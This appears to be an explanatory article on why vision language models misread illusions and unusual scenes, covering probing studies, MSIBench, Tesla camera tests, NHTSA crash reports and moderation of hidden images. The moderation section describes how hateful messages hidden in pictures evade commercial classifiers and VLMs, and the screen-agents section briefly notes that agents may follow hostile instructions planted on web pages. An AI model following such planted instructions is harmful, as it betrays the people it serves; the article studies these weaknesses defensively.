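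A probe can succeed partly by luck. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests 14 encoders, including those in recent open models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and retrains each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to see what luck alone would produce. The paper also warns that a failed probe doesn't prove the information is absent, since averaging the vectors may have hidden it. And because a probe is trained on the task, it may succeed at reading a detail that the language model never learned to read.

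Researchers can also trace attention. This is weaker evidence, because a model can attend to both orange circles without comparing their sizes.

The third method is to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, such a change makes open models treat a red flower as blue. But *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites evidence that this kind of steering, like probing, can exaggerate visual grounding unless researchers repeat the test without the image. If the result stays the same, the information must have come from somewhere else, such as the question.

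### Touching circles and crossing lines

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) introduced BlindTest, the best-known test of this kind. It has seven tasks with simple shapes, such as saying whether two circles overlap, counting the crossings of two lines, and counting interlocking rings. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 58% accuracy, compared with 24% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 78%.

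Most models understood the questions, since they did much better when the researchers moved the shapes apart. Familiarity also affected the answers. When there were more than five interlocking rings and Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted them, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time, presumably because the Olympic logo has five rings. It did this much less with pentagons. The ring errors resemble the errors on fake illusions, although nobody had designed the rings as a trick.

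The researchers then trained probes on the encoders of two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B and Phi-3.5. The table gives the lower and higher of the two results for each task.

| Task | Probe on the encoder | Probe after the connecting layer | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two circles overlap? | 99.8–100% | 99.7–100% | 73–84% |
| How many times do two lines cross? | 99.5–100% | 99.6–100% | 33–38% |

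Guessing among the three possible answers would get 33% of the line questions right. The encoders' output contained the information needed to answer, and the connecting layers preserved it. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also suggest that models fail because the encoder processes the picture before the question is available. Their own probes count against that idea for these two tasks, since the encoders captured the relevant detail without the question.

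The probes still have an advantage in this comparison because they learned from thousands of examples. But another result supports the same conclusion without any probe. LLaVA-OneVision's smallest and largest versions use the same vision encoder, yet the smallest averaged 19% on BlindTest and the largest 46%. The larger language model evidently extracted more information from the same type of visual input.

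These scores are from 2024 models, and current ones may do far better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 with thinking had little trouble with Watanabe's plain control shapes, but those required comparing two sizes, which is a different task from counting interlocking rings.

### Better encoders without better answers

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared encoders with the VLMs built on them in *Hidden in plain sight*, which is unrelated to the hidden-shape study with the same main title. They paired each of four encoders with the same language model, Vicuna, and tested each pair on six tasks that need little outside knowledge. In one task, a dot marks a point in the first picture, and the model must choose the matching point from four in the second.

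For most tasks, the researchers could read an answer from the encoder without training anything. They compared its vector at the first dot with its vectors at the four options and chose the option with the most similar vector. They also gave the VLM a blank image to measure how well it could answer from the question alone. The table compares CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images.

| Task | Guessing | DINOv2, read directly | CLIP, read directly | VLM with CLIP | Same VLM, blank image |
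|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is nearer | 50% | 89% | 85% | 62% | 62% |
| Same point in new light or from a new angle | 25% | 82% | 53% | 18% | 25% |
| Same part of a similar object | 25% | 54% | 38% | 30% | 30% |
| Part with the same use | 25% | 41% | 30% | 17% | 15% |
| Same style of art | 50% | 68% | 76% | 54% | 44% |
| Odd one out among 3D objects | 25–33% | 60% | 50% | 33% | 31% |

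Giving the VLM the picture barely improved its answers, except on art style. Changing the encoder didn't help either. The clearest case is the second task, where DINOv2 was 29 points better than CLIP when its features were read directly, but the VLM built on it scored 17%.

The gap is partly due to the setup. In the matching tasks, the direct reading starts from the dots' locations, while the VLM has to find the dots and match them to their letters. Fu and colleagues also say that they kept Vicuna fixed and trained only the connecting layer, so the language model could not learn to use the tokens. But they found similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose encoders were trained with the rest of the model.

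The researchers probed the layers between the encoder and the answer to find the weak point. Most of the visual information survived, though some declined sharply in the last layer. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports a similar pattern for outlining objects, where the information builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model and then falls steeply.

Fu and colleagues then trained each part of the VLM separately on 5,000 examples of a task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model usually helped most. If the encoder had been missing the detail, we would expect training it to help more. Learning a better prompt from 1,000 examples brought only small gains.

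Training the language model also reduced its preference for particular answers. The researchers measured how far its mix of answers was from the correct mix, using

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i|,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the model's answers that are option $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of questions for which $i$ is correct. On the task with new light or angles, this distance fell from 0.49 to 0.12 when they trained the language model, and stayed at 0.50 when they trained the encoder. A low distance doesn't mean the answers are right, since a model could choose each letter equally often at random. It does show that the old habit had weakened.

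### Where the loss occurs depends on the task

Some information does seem to be missing from the encoder. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) probed models at several stages and attributes their trouble with spatial arrangement to the encoder, but their trouble with counting and fine categories to the language model. Even when the problem is in the language model, the loss can happen at different points. On a set of ordinary photographs, probes on the encoders of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP both reached 98%. Probes on the language model's output stage reached only 58% for BLIP-2 but 95% for InstructBLIP, yet InstructBLIP stated the right answer only 70% of the time.

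*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), a later study, is closer to illusions because it deals with a depth cue. When a patterned surface tilts away from the viewer, its texture becomes finer with distance. The study tested whether VLMs could judge slant from texture, then probed the encoders of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Chameleon-7B. The raw patches contained almost no information about slant, but the encoders built it up, and the study attributes the failure to the stage where vision meets language. The models also did reasonably well after training on the task.

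*VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers a possible reason. Models match things much better when the things have names, although probes find enough information to match them with or without names. The paper proposes that a model turns a nameable object into a word and then compares words, which leaves it poorly equipped to compare shapes without names. A small difference between two circles is hard to name, but the whole picture is easy to label "Ebbinghaus illusion."

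### Attending to the evidence and still answering wrongly

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Seeing but Not Believing* that models often attend to the relevant detail in a picture even when their answers ignore it. They used pictures in which people had marked the area containing the answer, and compared the models' attention inside and outside that area. Early layers attended mostly to the question, but later layers concentrated on the marked area even when the final answer was wrong.

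Liu and colleagues used this attention to edit the picture:

1. On about 100 examples, they found the layers whose attention best matched the marked areas.
2. For a new picture, they averaged those layers' attention into a map $e$, then smoothed it and removed isolated spots.
3. They darkened the areas with little attention and gave the model the new picture.

The brightness $I$ of each pixel became

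$$I'=(0.5+0.5\,e)\,I,$$

so a pixel with no attention lost half its brightness and one with full attention kept all of it. Over eight open models, this raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Telling the models in words to look at the evidence raised it by only about 0.1.

The edit adds no information about the picture, so some of the original errors came from failing to use what was already there. The paper's title claims more than that. A model can attend to the right area without reading its contents correctly, and darkening everything else makes the task easier. For the LLaVA and InternVL models, the highlighting came from Qwen2.5-VL's attention rather than their own. The largest gain, 11 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, therefore shows that pointing to the evidence helps, but not that LLaVA had already found it.

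The tasks mostly involved finding text in documents, receipts and photographs. In a fake Ebbinghaus figure, finding the orange circles is easier than comparing their sizes. Highlighting the circles might still help by darkening the grey inducers, much as removing the inducers helped the DataCV entries.

### When the picture overrides what the model knows

Stored knowledge doesn't always override the picture. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed models pictures that contradict common sense, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had them complete sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the". LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78% without the picture and 17% with it, while "sun" rose to 26%. With the pictures, LLaVA still preferred the common-sense word in only 27% of 436 such examples. The pictures influenced Gemma 3 12B at least as strongly.

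To find out how the model settles such conflicts, the researchers picked the 20 attention heads that most favoured the word matching the picture and the 20 that most favoured the common-sense word. The first group directed about 60% of its attention to the image, and the second under 30%. They then multiplied the first group's attention to the image by $1-\lambda$ and the second group's attention to the text by $1+\lambda$, so a positive $\lambda$ favours knowledge and a negative one favours the picture. Varying $\lambda$ moved LLaVA's preference for the common-sense word between 16% and 74%. The same changes to 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect.

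The heads seem to matter mainly when picture and knowledge conflict. Reducing the first group's attention to the image did not change the models' accuracy on a standard test of whether an object is present. Blanking the parts of the picture that these heads attended to most also brought back the common-sense answer, while blanking random parts did very little. So the override depends on specific parts of the picture, as it should if the answer is grounded in the picture.

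*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) found that models can follow a picture even when they should rely on stored knowledge. Five open models answered questions about what is normally true. They got 86% to 96% right without a conflicting picture, but only 18% to 56% with one. In these models, the visual information took effect in earlier layers than the stored knowledge.

Vo and colleagues found the opposite with five-legged dogs, for which the models gave the usual number of legs. The most likely explanation is that a sun is a large object with a name, while a fifth leg or a slightly bigger circle is a detail. In Bayesian terms, the evidence for the sun is strong enough to outweigh the prior. But the studies used different models and questions, so this remains a guess. A test would make the same kind of change easier or harder to notice and track the attention heads that Ortu and colleagues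 identified.

### Which failure explains the illusion results?

None of the probe results above concerns a famous illusion, so any argument from them about those illusions is indirect. The table summarises which failure the internal evidence suggests.

| Models | Detail | More likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, Phi-3.5 | overlapping circles, crossing lines | language model doesn't use it |
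| Vicuna with CLIP or DINOv2 | matching points, relative depth | language model doesn't use it |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B, Chameleon-7B | slant from texture | language model doesn't use it |
| Models in *Response Wide Shut?*, including InstructBLIP and LLaVA-NeXT | spatial arrangement | encoder doesn't record it |

The closest thing to internal evidence on illusions is a plot by Sun and colleagues of Qwen2.5-VL's internal representations of their altered pictures. In the 72-billion-parameter version, pictures altered to different degrees formed clearly separate groups. So the model's representations reflect the change in some form, which seems to conflict with their view that the Qwen2.5 models fail because of limits in visual processing. But a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence, because the groups could reflect some other feature that changes with the strength of the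 alteration.

For closed models, researchers can study only the answers. In the plain controls, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 often gave answers that reflected the detail in the picture, so a failure to detect it is unlikely to explain most of these models' errors.

The inducers might still distort the sizes inside the encoder, and existing probes don't test this. One could train a probe to estimate the size difference between plain circles, keep its weights fixed, and apply it to genuine and fake Ebbinghaus figures. If the probe overestimated the relative size of the circle surrounded by small inducers, the encoder itself would have something like the human illusion. If the probe stayed accurate while the model wrongly answered "same", the error would arise after the encoder.

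This experiment requires access to a model's internal activations, which outside researchers have for Qwen or LLaVA but not for GPT-5 or Claude. Most of the evidence comes from open models with up to about 30 billion parameters, many of them from 2023 to 2025. The strongest closed models may combine pictures and words differently, and their better results on plain shapes suggest they at least use simple measurements more reliably.

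### Training a model to change its answer

If the language model receives the detail but doesn't use it, training is a more promising remedy than a better encoder. Fu and colleagues' gains from training on 5,000 examples support this, although the researchers don't recommend training on each task as a general solution. Training can also be more targeted. *Seen but Unsaid* cites two methods from 2025, one that adjusts only the visual tokens and selected attention paths, and one that adjusts only attention heads chosen for their role.

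*VLMs Need Words* taught models arbitrary names for new shapes, which closed much of the gap with familiar objects. The names probably help by giving the model another word to compare. This makes the method a poor guide to fixing errors on illusions, because a model that has learned the name of the Ebbinghaus figure already has the shortcut that causes the errors.

A more direct approach would reward the model for changing its answer when the picture changes. If training scores one answer at a time, it has the same weakness as an average benchmark score: always saying "same" or always following the inducers can earn half of the reward. Suppose instead that the model sees both versions and earns a reward only if it gets both right. If its chances of being right are $q_g$ on the genuine picture and $q_f$ on the fake one, and the two answers are independent, its expected reward is

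$$q_g\,q_f.$$

Both shortcuts now get zero reward, while a model that is right 80% of the time on each version averages 0.64. The training would also need pairs in which the answer should stay the same, such as a genuine illusion and its reversed version.

It is harder to tell whether the gains would carry over to new kinds of pictures. Mao and colleagues and Rostamkhani and colleagues both got large improvements from training, but each group's test pictures came from the same generator as the training pictures. Fu and colleagues saw a smaller gain on the 3D task, where the training pictures were less like the test pictures, though they also suspect that the task needs more abstract features.

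A probe trained on circles that barely touched or barely missed was also perfect on circles with larger overlaps or gaps, but one trained on the easy cases did poorly on the close ones. Training on small differences may therefore generalise better than training on obvious ones. To show that a model had learned to compare sizes, and hadn't just memorised a second answer for each famous figure, researchers would have to test it on illusions left out of training. They could train it on the Ebbinghaus and Ponzo figures, for example, and test it on the Müller-Lyer.

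## What illusions imply for agents in use

A model that misjudges the Ebbinghaus circles harms nobody. A similar mistake can do harm when a model's answer decides what a robot picks up, whether a car brakes or which pictures a website removes. Human and machine perception can differ in three ways that matter here:

- **The model sees what people do not.** In an example from the survey of illusions by Yang and colleagues, changes too small for people to notice made a captioning model describe two bears as "two sheep in a field".
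- **People see what the model does not.** Tu and colleagues give the example of an emergency signal hidden in a scene. People can read it once they adjust how they look at the picture, but the model misses it.
- **The model assumes the usual case when the scene is unusual.** Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Meets the Eye*, describe a photograph turned by 90 degrees, so that a wall runs along the bottom of the frame. A model took the wall for a concrete floor with people on it.

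Whether such a gap is dangerous depends on more than the model's error rate. A rough formula is

$$\text{expected harm per picture}=f\,e\,(1-c)\,h,$$

where $f$ is how often the difficult kind of picture turns up, $e$ is the model's error rate on it, $c$ is the share of errors that something else catches, and $h$ is the harm from an error that nothing catches. Illusion benchmarks measure only $e$. A model that fails on 90% of pictures of a kind that turns up once in a million makes about one error per million pictures. If it fails on only 1% of a kind that turns up once in a hundred, it makes 100. The calculation changes when someone wants the model to fail, because an attacker can supply the rare picture on purpose.

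The evidence therefore varies in strength. A laboratory demonstration shows that a model can make the error, and a product test shows that a system people already use can make it. Only a recorded incident shows that the situation arose in ordinary use and that no other check prevented the error.

### Photographs that misrepresent the scene

The rotated photograph comes from MSIBench, which Yang, Xiong and their team, who did not write the survey, released in August 2026. It tests models on what the team calls *situational illusions*, real scenes whose appearance differs from their physical state. For example, a mug full of milk can look upside down because the surface of the milk resembles the base of a mug. When asked to put a straw in it, a model planned to flip the mug first, which would spill the milk.

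The benchmark has 904 photographs from websites such as Reddit and from *IllusionBench+*. Every photograph comes with a true-or-false question and an open question. For 107 of the photographs, the model also receives an instruction and has to list two to six actions to carry it out. The researchers tested 20 models in 27 configurations, and the table gives a selection.

| Model | True or false | Open question | Action plan |
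|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 85.5% | 63.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.3% | 69.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 50.5% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 56.4% | 55.8% | 57.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 64.4% | 52.1% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 63.8% | 40.9% | 15.9% |

The true-or-false scores are the least informative. Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, beat GPT-5.5 on them but did much worse when it had to explain the scene, so part of its score may come from tending to give the same answer.

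The action plans are closest to real use, and the best model still got more than a third of them wrong. But a plan can fail for reasons unrelated to the illusion. MSIBench can't isolate the illusion's effect because it has no controls that pair the same instruction with an ordinary photograph, such as one of a mug that is obviously upright. Small differences between models also mean little with 107 pictures. For example, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini produced 47, 49 and 50 acceptable plans.

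Gemini's lead is uncertain too, because another Gemini model drafted the questions and judged the open answers and plans. People checked and revised the questions, and the judge was right more than 93% of the time in a pilot study, but it could still favour answers that resemble its own.

The lack of a human score is a more serious problem. Many of these photographs became popular because they confuse people, at least at first, so we can't tell how many of the models' mistakes people would also make. A robot in a kitchen could also move its camera, which would often resolve the confusion.

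Yang and colleagues classified the errors of Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned on. In 46% of them, the model had missed the relevant detail or relied on the wrong one. In 34%, it had the right details but connected them wrongly, often because of what it expected. For instance, it mistook shadows on a zoo hippopotamus for the straps of a harness. The remaining errors concerned the layout of the scene. By this classification, misplaced expectations are a common cause of error but not the main one, although the causes were inferred from the model's written answers.

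In the harder version, a description of the illusion preceded each question. This lowered the open models' average on open-ended questions from 50.1% to 46.6%, but raised the closed models' average from 61.1% to 62.1%. Perhaps the description misled the weaker models but helped the stronger ones recognize that the scene was deceptive.

MSIBench is laboratory evidence of risk. It shows that widely used models can plan the wrong action from a misleading photograph, but no robot carried out the plans.

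### Painted roads and projected signs

Driver-assistance systems provide stronger evidence because people have tested them on real cars. These systems encounter flat pictures of solid things every day, on buses and billboards. *EyeDAS* (2022) cites press reports that Tesla's Autopilot, while driving under human supervision, mistook a person on a bus poster for a real pedestrian and was confused by a billboard.

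Researchers have also projected images on purpose. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) summarises a Wired article about tests on Tesla and Mobileye systems, in which images lasting less than half a second could make a system halt or report the wrong speed. A human driver might ignore such an image. The systems' prior may have been too weak rather than too strong, since real road signs don't vanish after a fraction of a second.

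The best-known test is a March 2025 stunt described in Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*. Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, put up a foam wall that looked like a continuation of the road. A Tesla Model Y on Autopilot drove through it at 40 miles per hour, while a Lexus-based prototype with lidar stopped. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, so it detects a wall whatever picture is on it.

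Rober said that people would notice small inconsistencies in the picture and stop, but Popular Science mentions no test with human drivers. According to Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137*, critics said that he had used the Tesla system improperly and accused him of taking money from the company that made the lidar.

Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) reports that his 2022 Model Y didn't detect the wall and he had to brake. A 2025 Cybertruck stopped by itself on two runs. Its newer hardware and software may explain the difference, but its runs took place in the evening, according to MotorBiscuit, and a change in the light could have made the wall easier to recognise.

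These tests used actual products, but they had few runs and the cars differed in several ways. They show that some cars sold in recent years could mistake a picture of a road for a road, but not how often a current car would do so or where the error arose. *The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) describes a related weakness in models that estimate depth from a single image. The models predicted three-dimensional structure in ambiguous-looking surfaces that were flat or nearly flat, which the paper attributes to what they had learned about the usual meaning of a scene. Something similar could explain the error with the painted wall, but the study did not test Tesla's software.

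### What the crash records show

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated FSD crashes in poor visibility since 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine such crashes, one of them fatal. The conditions included glare and airborne material that blocks the view, such as fog or dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or did not warn the driver until just before impact.

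These crashes involve a failure of perception but not an illusion, because glare removes information from the picture, whereas in an illusion the picture is clear and the interpretation is wrong. The Bayesian account is still relevant to them. It says a noisier measurement should get less weight, but a system can make that adjustment only if it detects the added noise, and FSD apparently often didn't.

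Tesla told NHTSA that an update to how its system detects impaired cameras might have affected three of the nine crashes. The agency also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

The news reports of 2026 don't connect any crash to an illusion either. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths. Tesla redacted its explanations for the two stationary cars, and redactions also limit what the public can learn about the later three crashes, so the public record is too incomplete to rule out an illusion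 as a cause.

### Moderation that misses hidden pictures

Content moderation has a clearer link to the illusion studies, because some people deliberately hide messages in pictures. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) cite a report that users had spread hateful symbols and slogans this way. They assembled 1,571 generated pictures, each hiding a hateful word or symbol in an ordinary scene, and tested whether six moderation classifiers (four of them commercial services) and nine VLMs from 2023 and 2024 would detect the hidden content.

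The table shows how often some of these systems flagged a picture as hateful when the message was in plain view and when it was hidden. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2, the scores for hidden messages are averages over three versions of the question.

| System | Words, plain | Words, hidden | Symbols, plain | Symbols, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16, an open classifier | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% |
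| Microsoft's multimodal service | 21.7% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's Omni moderation | 4.3% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 3.0% | 89.7% | 4.3% |

GPT-4o flagged every plain message, so hiding the messages clearly caused its failure. OpenAI's classifier flagged only one of the 23 plain words and one of the 39 plain symbols, so its low scores on hidden messages are weak evidence about how it handles hidden shapes.

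This study tested products in use, since four of the classifiers were commercial services and the misuse was already happening. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the companies, and the services may have changed since. The underlying problem probably persisted, because the leading models of late 2025 still missed nearly all the hidden characters that Tu and colleagues placed in realistic scenes.

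Blurring the pictures and then increasing their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. But every picture in this comparison was hateful, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The result doesn't show how many harmless pictures would be removed if they were processed the same way.

*Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) included harmless pictures with hidden digits. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of hateful pictures a system flags and the share of harmless ones it accepts, so a system that flags everything scores 50%. Simple filters with fixed rules reached at most about 60%.

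Their own system makes seven versions of each picture, including the original, a blurred version and several that separate a figure from its background. It does the same to a library of known hateful words and symbols. It then compares the picture with each entry $j$ in the library:

$$S_j=\tau\sum_{k=1}^{7}\alpha_k\,s_{jk}.$$

Here $s_{jk}$ is the similarity between version $k$ of the picture and version $k$ of the entry, $\alpha_k$ is the weight the system gives that version, and $\tau$ is a scaling factor. The weights depend on the picture, so the system can rely on blurring for one picture and on outlines for another. A separate part of the network classifies the picture as harmful or not.

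This system reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2% on messages that were not in the training set, compared with 79.5% for one trained to use only the original version. It can compare a picture with new library entries without retraining, but it can't name a message that isn't in the library. The harmless test pictures contained only digits, whereas a real website would have to deal with hidden animals, logos and ordinary artwork.

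### Agents that read a screen

Some AI agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. All three perceptual gaps could affect them. The most worrying is probably the assumption that a screen has its usual layout. Suppose an update swaps the "Cancel" and "Delete" buttons in a program's dialogue box. An agent that recognises the box and clicks where "Cancel" used to be would delete the file.

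There is little direct evidence that agents make this mistake for the same reasons that models fail on illusions. MSIBench and VI-Probe contain no software screens, and MSIBench's plans are for physical tasks. Screens may also be easier because the important details are often words, which models read well, and an agent may be able to read the page's underlying code as well as its image. After a click, the agent can take another screenshot to check what happened, although that is too late if the action can't be undone.

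Hostile instructions on a web page are a different problem from illusions. An agent that follows them has read the screen correctly but trusted the wrong source. Better vision wouldn't prevent this, and might even help the agent read instructions that the page's author tried to hide from people.

A useful test would give an agent the same task on a familiar screen and on an altered version of it, with no hint that anything had changed. It would also need a third screen with an unfamiliar design but the same button positions as the altered one, to check whether the agent can find the buttons when it has no expectations about where they are.

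### Why famous illusions are weak evidence of danger

Few jobs require comparing two lines with arrowheads, so a low score on Müller-Lyer figures doesn't directly predict failure at work. Models fail on these figures partly because the figures are famous enough to have a textbook answer that a model can repeat. A photograph of a particular pressure gauge or a scan of a particular patient has no such answer.

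When a model counts four legs on a five-legged dog, the usual case has overridden the picture. Agents in use could fail in the same way, and on a medical scan this could hide the abnormality a doctor needs to know about. Whether they do has to be tested. GPT-5, for example, didn't show the same weakness on the industrial pictures in *Seeing What Is Actually There*.

Researchers therefore need to show the failure in the task itself. They could use a chart whose vertical axis runs downwards, a chest scan of a patient whose heart is on the right, or a gauge whose needle is far outside its normal range. They could start with the existing benchmarks of misleading charts, several of which Yang and colleagues cite. A benchmark also needs ordinary versions of these images, and controls that remove the familiar object but keep the measurement equally difficult.

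For the gauge, the control could be a plain dial with the same markings and needle positions. If $A$ is accuracy, the effect of expectation is roughly

$$(A_{\text{gauge, usual}}-A_{\text{gauge, unusual}})-(A_{\text{dial, usual}}-A_{\text{dial, unusual}}).$$

Suppose accuracy falls from 98% to 60% on the gauge and from 95% to 90% on the dial. The effect is then 38 minus 5, or 33 percentage points. If accuracy falls by 38 points on both, the unusual needle position is simply harder to read. VI-Probe makes the same comparison but divides instead of subtracting.

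To estimate the harm from even a large effect, a hospital would also need to know how often such scans occur and whether a doctor checks the answer. If such scans are rare, the problem can be worse, because a hospital might use a system for months before anyone sees it fail, and the failures would barely change its average accuracy.

### Safeguards and their costs

Another sensor helps when it fails for different reasons than the camera does. Lidar can detect a wall regardless of what is painted on it. In Rober's tests, the Lexus also stopped for a mannequin in rain and fog, where the Tesla struggled. But lidar adds hardware to every car, and the car needs a rule for what to do when the two sensors give conflicting readings. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar a "crutch", while some experts told Popular Science that autonomous systems based mainly on cameras might still be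 possible. Lidar can't help detect a hidden picture on a website, because the relevant information is all in the pixels.

Software can measure size, angle or colour in place of a model's judgement. The DataCV entries succeeded partly because a program did most of the comparing. But a program that compares two lines is useful only if the agent has found the correct lines and identified length as the property to measure. An agent that is confident of the usual answer may never call the program, so developers would have to make the measurement compulsory for important readings. This would add time to every picture to catch errors in a few.

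A cheaper method is to ask the model two opposite questions, as VI-Probe does. This doubles the number of calls and catches only contradictions. When GPT-5 got a VI-Probe picture wrong, it contradicted itself only about a fifth of the time, so the check would have missed the rest of its errors.

Instructions to look more carefully are also easy to add. On MSIBench, a prompt that told models to inspect the evidence, relate the objects to each other and only then reason about the scene raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on action plans from 39% to 52% and GPT-5.5's from 44% to 54%. The three open models' plan scores hardly changed. MSIBench has no ordinary scenes, so it doesn't show whether the prompt makes models treat ordinary scenes as deceptive. In VI-Probe, an instruction to set aside prior knowledge improved GPT-5's answers on altered illusions but made its answers on the originals much worse.

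Training had larger effects on open models. Five models improved by an average of 18 points on action plans after training on tasks built from 600 of the benchmark's photographs and 400 ordinary ones. The test photographs weren't used in training but came from the same collection, so the gain may be smaller on photographs from other sources.

Human review, the usual last resort, also has limits. In a study by Qu and colleagues, three team members judged the hateful pictures, knowing which messages to look for. They identified 540 of the 1,571 only after seeing blurred or shrunken versions. A moderator who sees only the original might approve many of these, so reviewers need the altered versions as well.

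The amount of work can also be prohibitive. The system that Chen and Soydaner built accepted 90.6% of harmless pictures, and its balanced accuracy implies that it flagged about 95.8% of hateful ones. Imagine a website that receives a million pictures, of which 100 hide a hateful message:

| | Pictures | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden hateful message | 100 | about 96 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 94,000 |

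Only about one flagged picture in a thousand would be hateful, and reviewing every flagged picture for ten seconds would take roughly 260 hours. The actual time would probably be lower, because the harmless test pictures contained hidden digits, which made them harder to tell from hateful ones than ordinary photographs are. Still, a safeguard that scores well on a balanced test can create a lot of review work where the problem is rare.

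FSD depends on the driver to take over, but a warning that arrives just before a crash leaves the driver no time to act. Human supervision helps only if the system can detect early enough that its view is unreliable, and NHTSA found this ability lacking.

### When humanlike illusions are useful

Removing every humanlike error isn't always the right goal. Road designers slow drivers down with markings that make them feel they are going faster, and architects use perspective to make small rooms feel larger. Yang and colleagues argue that a system working among people has to interpret such cues as people do. A model that only measured the road would report the markings correctly but might not explain why drivers brake there. Knowledge of how people perceive these cues would also help a system check advertisements for misleading scale or assess whether a witness could have misjudged a distance.

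Their stronger suggestion is that AI could benefit from some of these biases, such as the exaggerated contrast that helps radiologists. But software can increase the contrast in a copy of the image and keep the original brightness values for measurement. A model could then benefit from the illusion without reporting a distorted brightness as fact.

For most of these uses, a model needs to predict human illusions, not share them. An agent that designs a warning sign, for example, has to know both how large the letters are and how large they will look to a passing driver. In Chen's *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Claude Opus 5.5 roughly managed to predict human illusions without sharing them.
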